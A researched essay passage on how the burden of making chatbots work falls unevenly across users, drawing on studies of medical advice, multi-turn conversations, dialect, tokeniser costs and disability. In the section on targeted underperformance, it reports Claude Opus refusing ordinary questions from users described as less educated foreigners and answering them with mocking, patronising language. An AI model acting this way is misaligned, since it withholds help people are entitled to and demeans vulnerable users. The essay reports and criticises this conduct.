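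Shao and colleagues also compared how people learned with Claude in 19 countries, each with at least 2,000 conversations, but did not compare how often things went wrong. They correlated each country's figures with an index of its government's readiness for AI. Claude taught or explained about as often everywhere, with no detectable relationship to readiness (r = 0.16). In countries with higher readiness, more users asked for explanations (r = 0.54) and fewer took the output as it came (r = −0.46). Claude's behaviour thus varied less than its users' did. But 19 countries are few, the −0.46 correlation only just reached statistical significance, and people in different countries may bring Claude different work. The comparison is not evidence that users in poorer countries cause their own breakdowns.

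The data are also limited to one company's chatbot and leave out its coding and office agents. The tool could not link an abandoned chat to the new one a user opened in its place, which is probably why restarts make up only 0.8% of the responses. The records include the user's country and language but not class or disability. Nearly every conversation could go wrong for a small group of users even though the overall rate is 49.7%.

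### What people told the models, and what they took away

Researchers can't tell from a conversation log what a user left out, because they don't know what the user knew. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* by writing the facts themselves. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. These doctors agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

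Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each acted out one or two scenarios as though the illness were their own. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

When the models received the full scenario in writing, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do next, with 43% correct overall, and the models alone were correct in only 56.3% of cases. In a summary on their website, Bean and colleagues say that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. The results support that advice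 for naming a condition, but not for deciding what to do, where using a chatbot made no clear difference.

The researchers then searched the conversations to see whether the model had mentioned a relevant condition at any point.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
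| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the share fell from about 95% to about 69% on the way from the user to the model, and then to below 34.5% on the way back. The second loss was larger, at more than 34 points compared with about 26, though people who blame users' prompts are thinking of the first. Command R+ ranked last when tested alone but first in conversations with users. The differences between models in conversation are small enough to be chance, but they don't suggest that the model that performed best alone was the most useful to people.

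Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out what had gone wrong. In 16, the user's opening message gave only part of the information needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Several people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. One person seemed to hold back a symptom on purpose, to test the model's suggestions against it later.

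The models also contributed to the first loss. Two of them gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Two others based their answers on a single term that had little to do with the problem ("Saudi Arabia" in one case). One recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation, although the participants were British. In the worst example, two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither person could have found a reason for the difference in their own message.

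The second loss had less to do with prompts, because the model had already suggested the right answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their answers, of which 38.7% were right. Someone who picked at random from the model's suggestions would have done almost as well. Two participants explained their choice by treating the model as if it were human, and one of them said it had seemed confident. A layperson has little else to judge by when a chatbot lists several possible illnesses without making clear which fits best.

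An obvious weakness of the trial is that the participants were not ill. They earned £2.25 for working from a script, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or be too frightened to. The models also date from 2024, and no comparable trial of newer models with members of the public seems to have appeared since. Two papers from the summer of 2026, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) and *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), still rely on this trial for evidence of how patients fare. Newer models have more medical knowledge, and they may also ask more questions and rank their suggestions better. But the 2024 models already scored 94.9%, so more knowledge alone could do little to reduce either loss.

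Developers can't easily fill this gap by using models to simulate patients. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. How well the simulated patients did on a scenario was also unrelated to how well people did on it.

### Telling a model everything, but not all at once

In the medical trial, some users never gave the model the facts it needed. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the user gives every fact but spreads them over several messages. They split problems from standard tests into pieces, and a model playing the user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. In the conversational version, the user says a friend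 has sold his home and asks what profit he made, then gives the price, the repairs and the rise in value in separate messages.

The researchers ran more than 200,000 such conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Scores fell by an average of 39% compared with giving the model the whole problem at once. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message as a bulleted list, the models' scores were 95.1% of those on the original wording, so splitting up the problem did not cause the drop. The marking even favoured the conversations, since a model could try an answer after every message and its best attempt counted.

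To see what kind of failure this was, Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and calculated two measures from the spread of scores:

aptitude = 90th-percentile score

unreliability = 90th-percentile score − 10th-percentile score

Aptitude, a measure of how well a model does on a good run, fell by about 16%. Unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs on the same problem. The models could still solve most of the problems in conversation, but whether they did on a given attempt was largely luck.

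The most common problem was that the models answered too soon. A model that works out Josh's profit when given only what he paid has to invent the other figures. These stay in the conversation, and the model tends to build on them even after the user supplies the real ones. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and wrote long answers that introduced more assumptions. Models that reason at length before answering did no better, perhaps because their answers were a third longer. In a smaller experiment with two OpenAI models, splitting a problem into just two messages was enough to cause the drop in performance.

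The user in these conversations is not to blame, because people normally explain what they want a bit at a time, as the directors did in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment. If the model had waited or asked for more detail, it would have received all the information it needed.

Laban and colleagues also looked for remedies. Warning the model that facts might arrive over several messages improved scores by about 1%. Repeating all the user's earlier messages at every turn helped more, but scores stayed below those the models got when everything came in a single message. The researchers advise users to start a new chat when a conversation goes wrong and to put all the requirements in its first message. They call this workaround cumbersome, and it puts the work of adapting on the user. She has to notice that the conversation has failed, gather up what she has said and begin again because the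 model mishandled facts it already had.

The user in these tests was a model, and the medical trial gives a reason to doubt that the 39% would apply exactly to people. Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse, because people change their minds and misunderstand terms. But people can also tell a model that it has gone wrong, as some of the medical participants did, while the simulated user only supplied the next piece. The tests were all in English and had answers a program could score, so they don't cover a task like the tenant's letter, where much depends on tone.

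Newer models lose somewhat less accuracy. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the tests with models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%. Some of these models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. Their successors may do better still. But six points is a small gain, given how greatly models improved over the same period at tasks that users specify in full.

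Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, argue that the loss comes from the model's behaviour rather than its ability, because the same model succeeds when it gets all the facts at once. They tested this by training five small models in two stages. In the first, the models learned from examples to hold back, or to ask for a specific missing detail, until they had all the facts. This made them hold back too often. In the second, each model learned to answer at the end of a conversation as it would have if all the facts had come in one message. On school mathematics problems, the training recovered 75% to 100% of the loss and shortened conversations by up to a third. Whether these gains carry over to large commercial models and real users is less certain, since this study also used simulated users.

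### Why users can't easily tell what went wrong

A user who gets a poor answer has to work out whether she left something out, worded her question badly, misread the reply or was unlucky. This takes metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues studied it in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) by asking 15 people to think aloud while they looked for health information with a chatbot. Each person worked through two of six scenarios, which the researchers wrote with a hospital doctor about common problems such as migraine, insomnia and high blood pressure. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and looked like an ordinary commercial one, except that the scenario stayed on the screen beside the chat.

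According to earlier research reviewed by Ramesh and colleagues, people often can't tell whether a prompt was effective, and they seldom check their own understanding unless they run into difficulty or someone asks them to. A fluent, plausible answer gives them neither reason to check. Someone who leaves out the one symptom that matters may get a sensible reply about the symptoms she did mention, with no sign that anything is missing. Ramesh and colleagues argue that general-purpose chatbots leave people to judge their prompts and check their understanding with little guidance, often without realising how much work this involves. With fifteen participants, their study can show how people do this work, but not how common each difficulty is or who has most trouble with it.

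The results of Laban and colleagues suggest another reason why users struggle to judge whether rewording helped. If the same facts can produce answers that score 50 points apart, a better second answer doesn't show that the second wording was better. The user may credit a phrase that made no difference and keep using it for months. To find out what helped, she would have to try each wording several times and compare the results, as researchers do, and hardly anyone writing to a landlord will do that.

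Some conversations break down because the user can't follow the model's answer, even though the request gave enough information and the answer is correct. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* looked for such breakdowns in about 43,100 conversations on finance and 41,500 on health. The conversations took place between July and October 2025, nearly all with ChatGPT, and people in the United States had agreed to share them for payment. The study treated it as a sign of difficulty when a user repeated an earlier request in similar words or told the chatbot that its answer was confusing.

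Conversations in which people were trying to learn about finance had 2.6 times the odds of a complaint about a confusing answer, compared with conversations without that aim. Someone who asks what a pension is may write a clear question and still lack the background to understand an accurate reply, which is not a failure of prompting.

Shorter or plainer answers weren't consistently associated with less difficulty. In the finance conversations, longer answers came with fewer complaints of confusion when their information was spread out, and more when it was dense. Headings and bullet points came with slightly more repeated requests in both the finance and health conversations, but with fewer complaints of confusion in the health ones. The study didn't vary the answers experimentally, so it can't show that any of these features caused the difficulty. But its results cast doubt on the idea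 that a developer could solve the problem with a standing instruction to be brief.

The odds of a repeated request were about four times as high in conversations with Google's Gemini as in those with ChatGPT, after the analysis adjusted for the topic, the user's aim, and the length and readability of the prompts. If users' wording explained most breakdowns, the gap would probably be smaller. But people chose their own chatbot, and only about 3,000 of the conversations were with Gemini, so the gap may partly reflect who used Gemini and for what.

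*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* identifies repeated requests by their shared words, so it misses requests that a person repeats in entirely different words. People who are good at rewording may therefore appear to have less trouble than they do.

### Leaving something out is not the same as being at fault

Users are not necessarily at fault when they leave something out. A patient who tells a doctor only that she feels dizzy has left out almost everything, but nobody blames her for it. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important, and say that AI systems for patients will need similar skills.

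*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how models advise patients on the care they need, gives an example of what a model can learn by asking questions. If a patient who has described their symptoms vaguely then mentions weakness on one side of the body, they need emergency help. If they mention only a skipped meal and a quick recovery, they may just need advice on looking after themselves. The best reply to the vague description may therefore be a few well-chosen questions and a brief safety warning, instead of a long answer that covers both possibilities. A patient who thinks she slept badly on her arm can't be expected to mention the weakness unprompted. Such cases matter because many people now consult a chatbot before they see anyone. In a 2026 poll that *CARE-Bench* cites, 32% of American adults had used one for health information in the past year, and 41% of those gave deciding whether to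 see a professional as a major reason.

Some researchers have begun to design tests that make the model responsible for asking questions. *ELICITED* (2026) puts a model in the role of the clinician who decides how urgent a case is, hides the facts that a patient could report, and scores the model on how many of them its questions bring out. A model that waits for a complete description would do badly. By contrast, medical exam questions supply the relevant facts from the start. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* argues that developers who cite exam scores are claiming an ability that the exams don't test. Its experiment compared commercial models with and without a short instruction on how to handle the questioning stage.

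If developers can teach language models to ask for missing information, a model's failure to ask reflects what its developers chose to train. The small models that Chen and colleagues trained did learn to ask for specific missing facts. It might still seem unfair to expect this of a language model, because *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* argues that training teaches a model to continue the text in front of it, which does nothing to help it register what is absent. A column in BMJ (2026) goes further and holds that language models lack the clinical reasoning needed to judge what to include and what to set aside. But *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* also grants that the best models now match or exceed doctors on demanding diagnostic tasks, and says that knowledge is not what they lack.

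Medicine is a favourable case for this argument because doctors have a professional duty to ask questions and patients expect them to. People don't expect this of a search engine, and someone who wants a recipe for lentil soup would rather get it without answering questions first. Outside medicine, how much a chatbot should ask depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do and whether the chatbot could have detected that information was missing.

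The tenant's letter meets both conditions. A wrong guess could have started a quarrel with her landlord, and anyone who knows that housing law differs between countries would know to ask which country she lived in. It is less clear who should have raised her arrears. Only she could say that she was two weeks behind with the rent, but an experienced housing adviser would probably have asked whether her rent was up to date before helping her write to the landlord, because it affects how firmly she can safely write. Knowing that arrears matter is part of the adviser's expertise. People who come to a chatbot for such expertise often don't know which facts to mention, and they can't reasonably be blamed for that.

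Users bear some responsibility. The participant who held back a symptom to test the model had little reason to complain if its first suggestions were wrong. A user who knows that a report has to be in French and that the model can't guess this, but doesn't say so, is at fault if the draft is in English. The model's questions also help only if the user answers them, and she may have good reasons not to tell a company about her debts.

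Blaming the developer requires the same care. More than a quarter of the friction that Shao and colleagues counted came from things Claude couldn't do. Such a limit becomes a fault only when the system doesn't disclose it at once and instead makes a confident attempt, so that the user spends half an hour finding out.

None of the studies sorted breakdowns by whether a competent helper would have asked a clarifying question. Until someone does, the 19.4% of friction that Shao and colleagues trace to the user alone is best read as an upper limit on the share for which only users are responsible. It includes people who knew what they were leaving out and people who had no way of knowing and whom the model didn't ask.

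## How the cost differs by class, education and language

The burden of adapting to a chatbot can differ between groups for three reasons. First, people may word the same need differently, and models may handle some wordings better than others. Second, a model may answer the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking. Third, each attempt may take more time or money for some people, even if everyone needs the same number of attempts. A course in prompting might help with the first problem, but it can't help with the second, because the wording is already the same.

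### Class and the wording of prompts

The 19-country comparison by Shao and colleagues contained no information about class. For *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) asked 1,000 native English speakers in the UK and the US to place themselves on a ten-rung social ladder. The researchers counted the bottom three rungs as lower class, the next four as middle class and the top three as upper class. Participants also provided 6,482 prompts that they said they had sent to chatbots.

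Lower-class participants wrote prompts averaging 27.0 words, compared with 22.3 for middle-class and 18.4 for upper-class participants. Only the gap between lower and upper was statistically significant. The researchers suspect that upper-class people need fewer words because they know more, but their vocabulary tests found no significant difference between the classes. Upper-class prompts were also slightly more abstract, scoring 2.57 on a scale from one (abstract) to five (concrete), compared with 2.66 for lower-class prompts. Lower-class participants wrote "hello" and "thank you" a little more often. The paper's summary lists this among its findings, although the difference could be due to chance.

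These differences are slight. A simple program that guessed a writer's social class from the words in a prompt scored 39 out of 100, compared with 25 for always guessing the most common class.

Class made a clearer difference to how often people used chatbots and what they used them for. Lower-class participants used them less often, and more for entertainment, brainstorming and general knowledge. Middle- and upper-class participants used them more for work, study, writing, coding and data analysis. On money, a lower-class participant asked how to reduce debt, while an upper-class participant asked how long to invest. Differences in what people asked for may therefore explain part of the gap in length.

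Bassignana and colleagues found differences in prompts but didn't measure the answers, so their study doesn't show that lower-class users get worse ones. They say that no standard test yet shows how class affects a system's performance. Lower-class users wrote longer prompts, and extra detail often helps a model, so the difference could even work in their favour. The participants were also paid online workers, who may be more at ease with technology than most people, and some may have had a chatbot invent their prompts.

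Developers who rely on automatic tests will learn less about the uses that lower-class participants in the survey reported. Those uses included open conversation and brainstorming, which need human judgement, whereas the mathematics problems and summaries that higher-class participants asked for more often suit tests with a reference answer.

### Writing in a second language

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tests more directly whether wording affects the answer, by varying the fluency of prompts. The researchers took Chinese-language requests for help with writing tasks that people had sent to chatbots, and a model translated each one into several English versions, from very poor to excellent. The versions varied in five qualities that teachers use to mark learners' essays: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and layout). The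 researchers gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and another model scored the answers out of five.

An extra point for one of these qualities, on a four-point scale, was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 in the answer's score. If the effect is constant, going from the bottom of the scale to the top would correspond to a rise of 0.12 to 0.42. By comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 higher.

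The models seldom copied spelling mistakes into their answers, but a badly organised prompt, or one with a narrow vocabulary, tended to get an answer with the same weakness. Someone who asks a chatbot to write an email because her English is limited may therefore get a less organised email than a fluent writer would.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The "content" score partly measures how fully the writer develops an idea, so a version that scored low on content may have lost part of the request. When Zhou and colleagues compared prompts with closely matched meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics still helped. Organisation made almost no difference, and better grammar went with slightly worse answers. The scores agreed only moderately with those of human judges (a correlation of 0.55), and a model imitating learners produced the mistakes.

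The researchers examined only the first answer, so they can't say how many extra messages a less fluent writer needs. They argue that anyone who starts with a worse answer needs more turns and time to catch up, and that "this additional interaction burden is itself an equity cost". They also discarded the shortest 5% of prompts and most of the remaining ones under 30 tokens, so they would probably have excluded the six words that the tenant in Leeds typed.

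### Dialects of English

A person can write fluently in a dialect that differs from most of the text a model learned from. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used a program to rewrite multiple-choice questions in six varieties of English. For African American English, the program turns "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". The researchers left the answer options unchanged and tested three models, all small or now old.

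They report falls in accuracy of up to 20%, but that figure covers only questions the model had first answered correctly in standard American English, so any changed answer counts as a loss. By this count, the smallest model, Gemma 2B, lost 15.6 points on MMLU, a broad exam, when the questions were in African American English. Over all the questions, it scored 34.2% in African American English and 34.1% in standard English. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so many of its original correct answers were probably luck, and the rewording mostly changed which questions it happened to get right.

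The strongest of the three models, GPT-4o mini, lost 0.7 to 2.3 points across all the questions in African American English and 1.6 to 3.1 points in Singaporean English. These losses are small, but the questions tested exactly the same knowledge.

Pan and colleagues attributed much of the loss to a few grammatical features: "y'all", leaving out "is" or "are", and using "it" where standard English uses "there". On questions where one of these features could occur, that feature alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss. Developers might therefore help speakers of several dialects at once by training models on a few features.

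Rewritten exam questions poorly represent how people talk. Pan and colleagues cite research in which texts by human writers of African American English caused larger losses than rewritten texts did, so their own figures may be too low. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) instead uses excerpts from recorded interviews with speakers across the United States. One test examines whether a model continues in the speaker's variety or switches to mainstream American English.

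According to *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), models writing in the dialect used too few of its grammatical features, which matters to speakers who want a text in their own voice. The models also still expressed stereotypes about African Americans' upbringings, though in a very positive tone.

Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found something similar for class in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* They collected posts and video captions from online communities concerned with poverty or with pastimes such as golf and sailing, then asked four models, including GPT-5, to continue the openings. The models adapted their style only a little and tended to imitate upper-class writing better. When the prompt stated the writer's class, the models often exaggerated the differences. A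 user whose style a model imitates badly has to rewrite more of the draft or accept one that doesn't sound like her, though neither study measured how much rewriting people do.

### Typing errors and tone in messages to a doctor

Small differences in wording can also change medical advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways without changing the medical facts. They added typos and extra spaces to imitate the writing of patients with limited English or little skill with technology. Other changes made the tone hesitant or dramatic. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered the original and altered messages.

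Asking a model the same thing twice can produce different advice, so the researchers counted only the changes beyond that variation. Typos changed the advice on whether a patient could manage at home in an extra 7% of cases, and dramatic language changed it in an extra 13%. The changes went in both directions, but more often towards less care. Averaged over all nine alterations, the models switched to recommending home care in about 5% more cases, and did so wrongly in about 4% more.

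Typos alone had a weaker effect. They shifted advice towards home care by about 1% overall, which could be chance, although wrong advice to stay at home rose by nearly 2%. Extra spaces produced a shift of 3.6%. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a rise of 7 to 9% in advice to manage at home, but in the paper that range describes changes in either direction.

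The researchers also tested simulated conversations between patients and models, in which diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7 points. Swapping the patient's gender or putting the text in capitals lowered accuracy about as much as adding typos did, which looks more like general fragility than a penalty for bad spelling. Gourabathina and colleagues say they want to show that answers change, not that a particular alteration reliably makes them worse.

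In related work, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human readers are swayed as easily as models. Four models and 36 medical students were given 800 versions of medical cases, and no student saw two versions of the same case. When only the tone or the patient's gender changed, the models altered their recommendations more than the students did. But the students disagreed with one another more than the models did, and summaries written by an AI model changed the students' recommendations more than the models'. Experienced doctors may also respond differently from medical students.

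Wording can also be a clue to who is writing. *The Medium is the Message* removed all signs of gender from patients' messages and asked each model to guess whether the patient was male or female. The advice still differed between patients the model guessed were male and those it guessed were female. A model may therefore respond differently to misspelled or dialect English both because the words are harder to interpret and because of what they suggest about the writer. The tests of dialect and typing errors can't separate these two causes.

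### The same question from different people

One way to separate them is to keep the question fixed and change only what the model is told about the person. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, did this by putting a short biography before each test question. One described Dr Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate. Another, written in broken English, described Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, had little schooling, and likes fishing and repairing old cars. For comparison, the models also answered every question without a biography.

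The questions came from two sets, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all did significantly worse for less educated users and for non-native speakers. On the science questions, GPT-4's drops in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but Claude Opus was significantly less accurate for less educated users. Overall, accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

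Refusals followed a narrower pattern.

| Model | No biography | Less educated American | Highly educated foreigner | Less educated foreigner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3.61% | 3.01% | 3.77% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 | 1.95% | 1.55% | 0.60% | 1.83% |

Claude was the only model that refused more often, and only with users who were both foreign and less educated. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated ones. Some responses imitated broken English. Claude wouldn't tell one villager when ovulation usually occurs, partly because the question was unrelated to his interests in fishing, cars and folk music. It answered the same question correctly when it wasn't given a user biography.

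Because of Alexei's English, it is unclear whether Claude was reacting to his schooling, his nationality or his grammar. Another experiment therefore used pairs of biographies with very similar language and the same hobbies but different levels of education. Claude answered 94.8% of the science questions correctly for a highly educated Iranian and 69.3% for a less educated one. For the two Americans, the figures were 94.1% and 91.7%. The scores count refusals as incorrect, so refusals may explain part of the gap. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in this experiment.

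Llama 3's results show why comparing two biographies is safer than comparing a biography with none. Its science score was 88.7% with no biography, 67.4% with the highly educated American's and 74.3% with the less educated American's. With two other biographies of highly educated Americans, it scored 89.1% and 90.2%, so something other than schooling or nationality must have lowered the score to 67.4%.

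The biographies are also caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. But a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could use similar facts without the user repeating them, and a system that infers its users' traits poses further risks.

The paper appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026, but its models date from 2024. Evidence on newer models is indirect. *HealMed* (2026) counted explicit refusals to answer open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 1.5% of the questions in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu, but none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Outright refusals may have become rare, at least in those two models. But *HealMed* varied the language of the questions instead of who was asking, and its count of refusals would not include wrong or condescending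 answers. So although the 11% figure is good evidence that a leading model once treated some people this way, it is weak evidence about the models people use now.

If a current model did behave like this, prompting skill would hardly help Alexei, because his question already matched Dr Williams's word for word. He could adapt only by hiding who he was, whereas the developer could correct the model for everyone.

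### What each attempt costs

Language also affects the price of an attempt. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens. Developers usually build the tokeniser from a collection of text dominated by English, and it keeps frequent sequences of letters whole. Common English words are therefore often a single token, while words in many other languages break into several. Researchers measure the difference with translations of the same text:

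token ratio = tokens in the translation ÷ tokens in the English text

*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) tested nine tokenisers on 2,009 sentences in the languages of India. With the tokeniser OpenAI uses for both GPT-4o and GPT-5, the ratio was 1.57 for Hindi, 1.82 for Marathi, 5.01 for Odia and 13.72 for Santali in its own script.

Their price example is a business whose support chatbot holds 100,000 conversations a month on GPT-4o. In English, each conversation has 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens. The month's 80 million input tokens cost $200 at $2.50 per million, and its 40 million output tokens cost $400 at $10 per million, for a total of $600, or about 56,640 rupees. The cost in each of the other languages is this total multiplied by that language's token ratio.

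| Language | Token ratio | Monthly cost on GPT-4o (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 56,640 |
| Hindi | 1.57 | 89,145 |
| Marathi | 1.82 | 102,829 |
| Odia | 5.01 | 283,601 |

The calculation assumes that customers and the chatbot use the same language and that support conversations split into tokens the same way the test sentences do. The gap would be narrower if the chatbot's fixed instructions were in English.

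The choice of model can affect the price more than the language does. On Sarvam 105B, from an Indian company, the same service costs about 3,600 rupees in English and 5,100 in Odia. The Odia price is less than a fiftieth of what it is on GPT-4o. Arimbur and colleagues didn't compare the quality of the answers, so the cheaper service might also be worse.

Newer tokenisers have reduced the gap, but unevenly. With GPT-4's tokeniser, the predecessor of the one in the table, the ratio was 4.78 for Hindi and 12.48 for Odia, but Santali's ratio was slightly lower than with the newer one. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, found that the ratio for Amharic fell from about 10 to 6.8 between the same two tokenisers. For languages in the Ethiopic script, which Amharic uses, *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports a ratio of 7.36 with OpenAI's newer tokeniser but 2.47 with Google's Gemma 4. OpenAI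 could therefore probably reduce the ratio for these languages much further.

A language can need more tokens than English even if it uses the Latin alphabet. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found that Yoruba needs 2.37 times as many, perhaps because its accents and dots are rare in the text used to build the tokeniser. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026), which tested seven tokenisers from widely used models, found that even French needs 31% to 58% more tokens than English.

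Arimbur's team, Câmara and Serval develop their own tokenisers or models, which gives them an interest in finding large gaps. But Roy and colleagues, who work at American universities, found a ratio of 1.56 for Bengali in programming lessons. This is close to the ratios that Arimbur's team (1.72) and Câmara (1.69) found for other kinds of text.

People who use a free plan or a flat-rate subscription don't pay these bills directly. They may still reach a usage limit sooner, if the company counts tokens, and they can fit less into a conversation, because a model can process only so many tokens at once. Roy and colleagues estimate that a limit of 128,000 tokens holds only as much Yoruba as 54,000 tokens would hold of English. Once a conversation exceeds the limit, the system may drop early messages, and the user has to explain herself again.

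Repeated attempts add to the gap, because many systems send the model the whole conversation again with each new message. If every exchange adds *k* tokens, then over *n* exchanges the model has to read

k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

Suppose an English speaker gets a usable letter after two exchanges and a Marathi speaker needs three. If each exchange adds *k* tokens in English and the model rereads the whole conversation each time, it processes 3*k* tokens for the English speaker. Marathi takes 1.82 times as many tokens, so the model processes 6*k* × 1.82, or about 10.9*k*, for the Marathi speaker, which is 3.6 times as much. The extra exchange doubles the ratio that the tokeniser alone would produce. Companies can reduce the difference in price by charging less for text that the model has already processed.

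Some price lists widen the gap further. Google charges twice as much per input token for Gemini 3.1 Pro once a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation of a long task, the French version passed that length at turn 29 and the English version at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as an English one.

Users can sometimes save tokens by changing how they write. Many people in India already type Hindi in Latin letters. With GPT-4's tokeniser, writing 12 South Asian languages in Latin letters cut the number of tokens to 25–53% of the number in their own scripts. With GPT-4o's, it makes little difference for most of these languages. With Sarvam's newer tokeniser, it usually uses more tokens, so people who had learned to write in Latin letters to save money would have to switch back.

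Each attempt also takes time, and how much depends partly on the device. In *The AI Gap*, people of all classes were about equally likely to use a smartphone every day, but daily use of laptops and tablets was less common in the lower class. Correcting a long prompt is probably slower on a phone. The survey didn't time anyone, so it can't show how much slower, or whether people with only a phone give up sooner.

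### Older adults and people with low literacy

None of these studies measured how age or literacy affects the work of using a chatbot. Bassignana and colleagues asked participants their age, but their analysis compares classes. They also recruited people who answer written surveys online, which probably left out most people who struggle to read.

The altered messages in *The Medium is the Message* are not a substitute for messages from real users. They use typos and extra spaces to represent little skill with technology, but an older person who is new to chatbots may write slowly and spell perfectly. A short education is also not the same as low literacy. Alexei had little schooling, according to his biography, but he could read the reply.

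People who read with difficulty may find the chatbot's answer a bigger obstacle than the prompt. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, the larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, when participants had to pick it out of the conversation. Researchers can't detect that loss by scoring a model's answers, even if they carefully vary the spelling of the prompts. To measure it, they would have to watch people with different levels of literacy read real answers and act on them. They would need to do the same with disabled people, whose extra work may be in operating the chatbot.

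## What disabled people must do to use AI systems

Access labour is the extra work disabled people do to make a tool or setting usable for them. If a blind programmer's screen reader, which reads the screen aloud, doesn't work with her company's software, she might ask a sighted colleague to describe what is on the screen, or spend her evenings writing a small tool of her own. Tang and colleagues count the emotional strain of arranging accommodations as part of this work, and note that much of it is hidden.

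With a chatbot, access labour comes on top of the rewording and checking that everyone does, and it slows some of those steps. Two people may send the same prompt and get the same page-long reply, and logs of their conversations would show no difference even if one skimmed the reply in ten seconds and the other listened to it for three minutes.

Most of the available figures come from an American Foundation for the Blind survey, which questioned 1,735 adults in the United States between July and October 2025, including 1,070 with a disability or health condition. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports the general results, and *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) covers the findings on image descriptions, captions and communication devices.

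The survey included only people who already used AI at least occasionally, so it left out those who had given up because they couldn't operate it. About 72% of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree and 84% had a job. The sample included 368 blind or low-vision people but only 31 with a speech disability and nine with an intellectual disability. "AI" also covered Siri, Alexa and automatic captions, so some of the answers are about systems older and simpler than today's chatbots.

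Even among these fairly privileged users, 10% of the disabled participants had run into an accessibility barrier while learning to use AI, compared with 4% of the others. The usual barriers were videos they couldn't follow, material that was hard to understand, and training that required a mouse.

### Checking what one cannot see

Blind people use AI models to read labels and letters, describe photographs and find out what is in a tin. In Hanuschock and Silverman's survey, 51% of the 290 blind or low-vision people who used such descriptions did so every day, compared with 9% of sighted users. Mistakes in the descriptions had hurt 21% of the blind and low-vision users and 9% of the sighted ones. People who use the descriptions daily have more chances to encounter a bad mistake, so the gap doesn't come only from being unable to check them.

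One participant asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of topical medication, and it answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The participant noticed the error because the answer was absurd, but a wrong dose of the right medicine would have sounded plausible.

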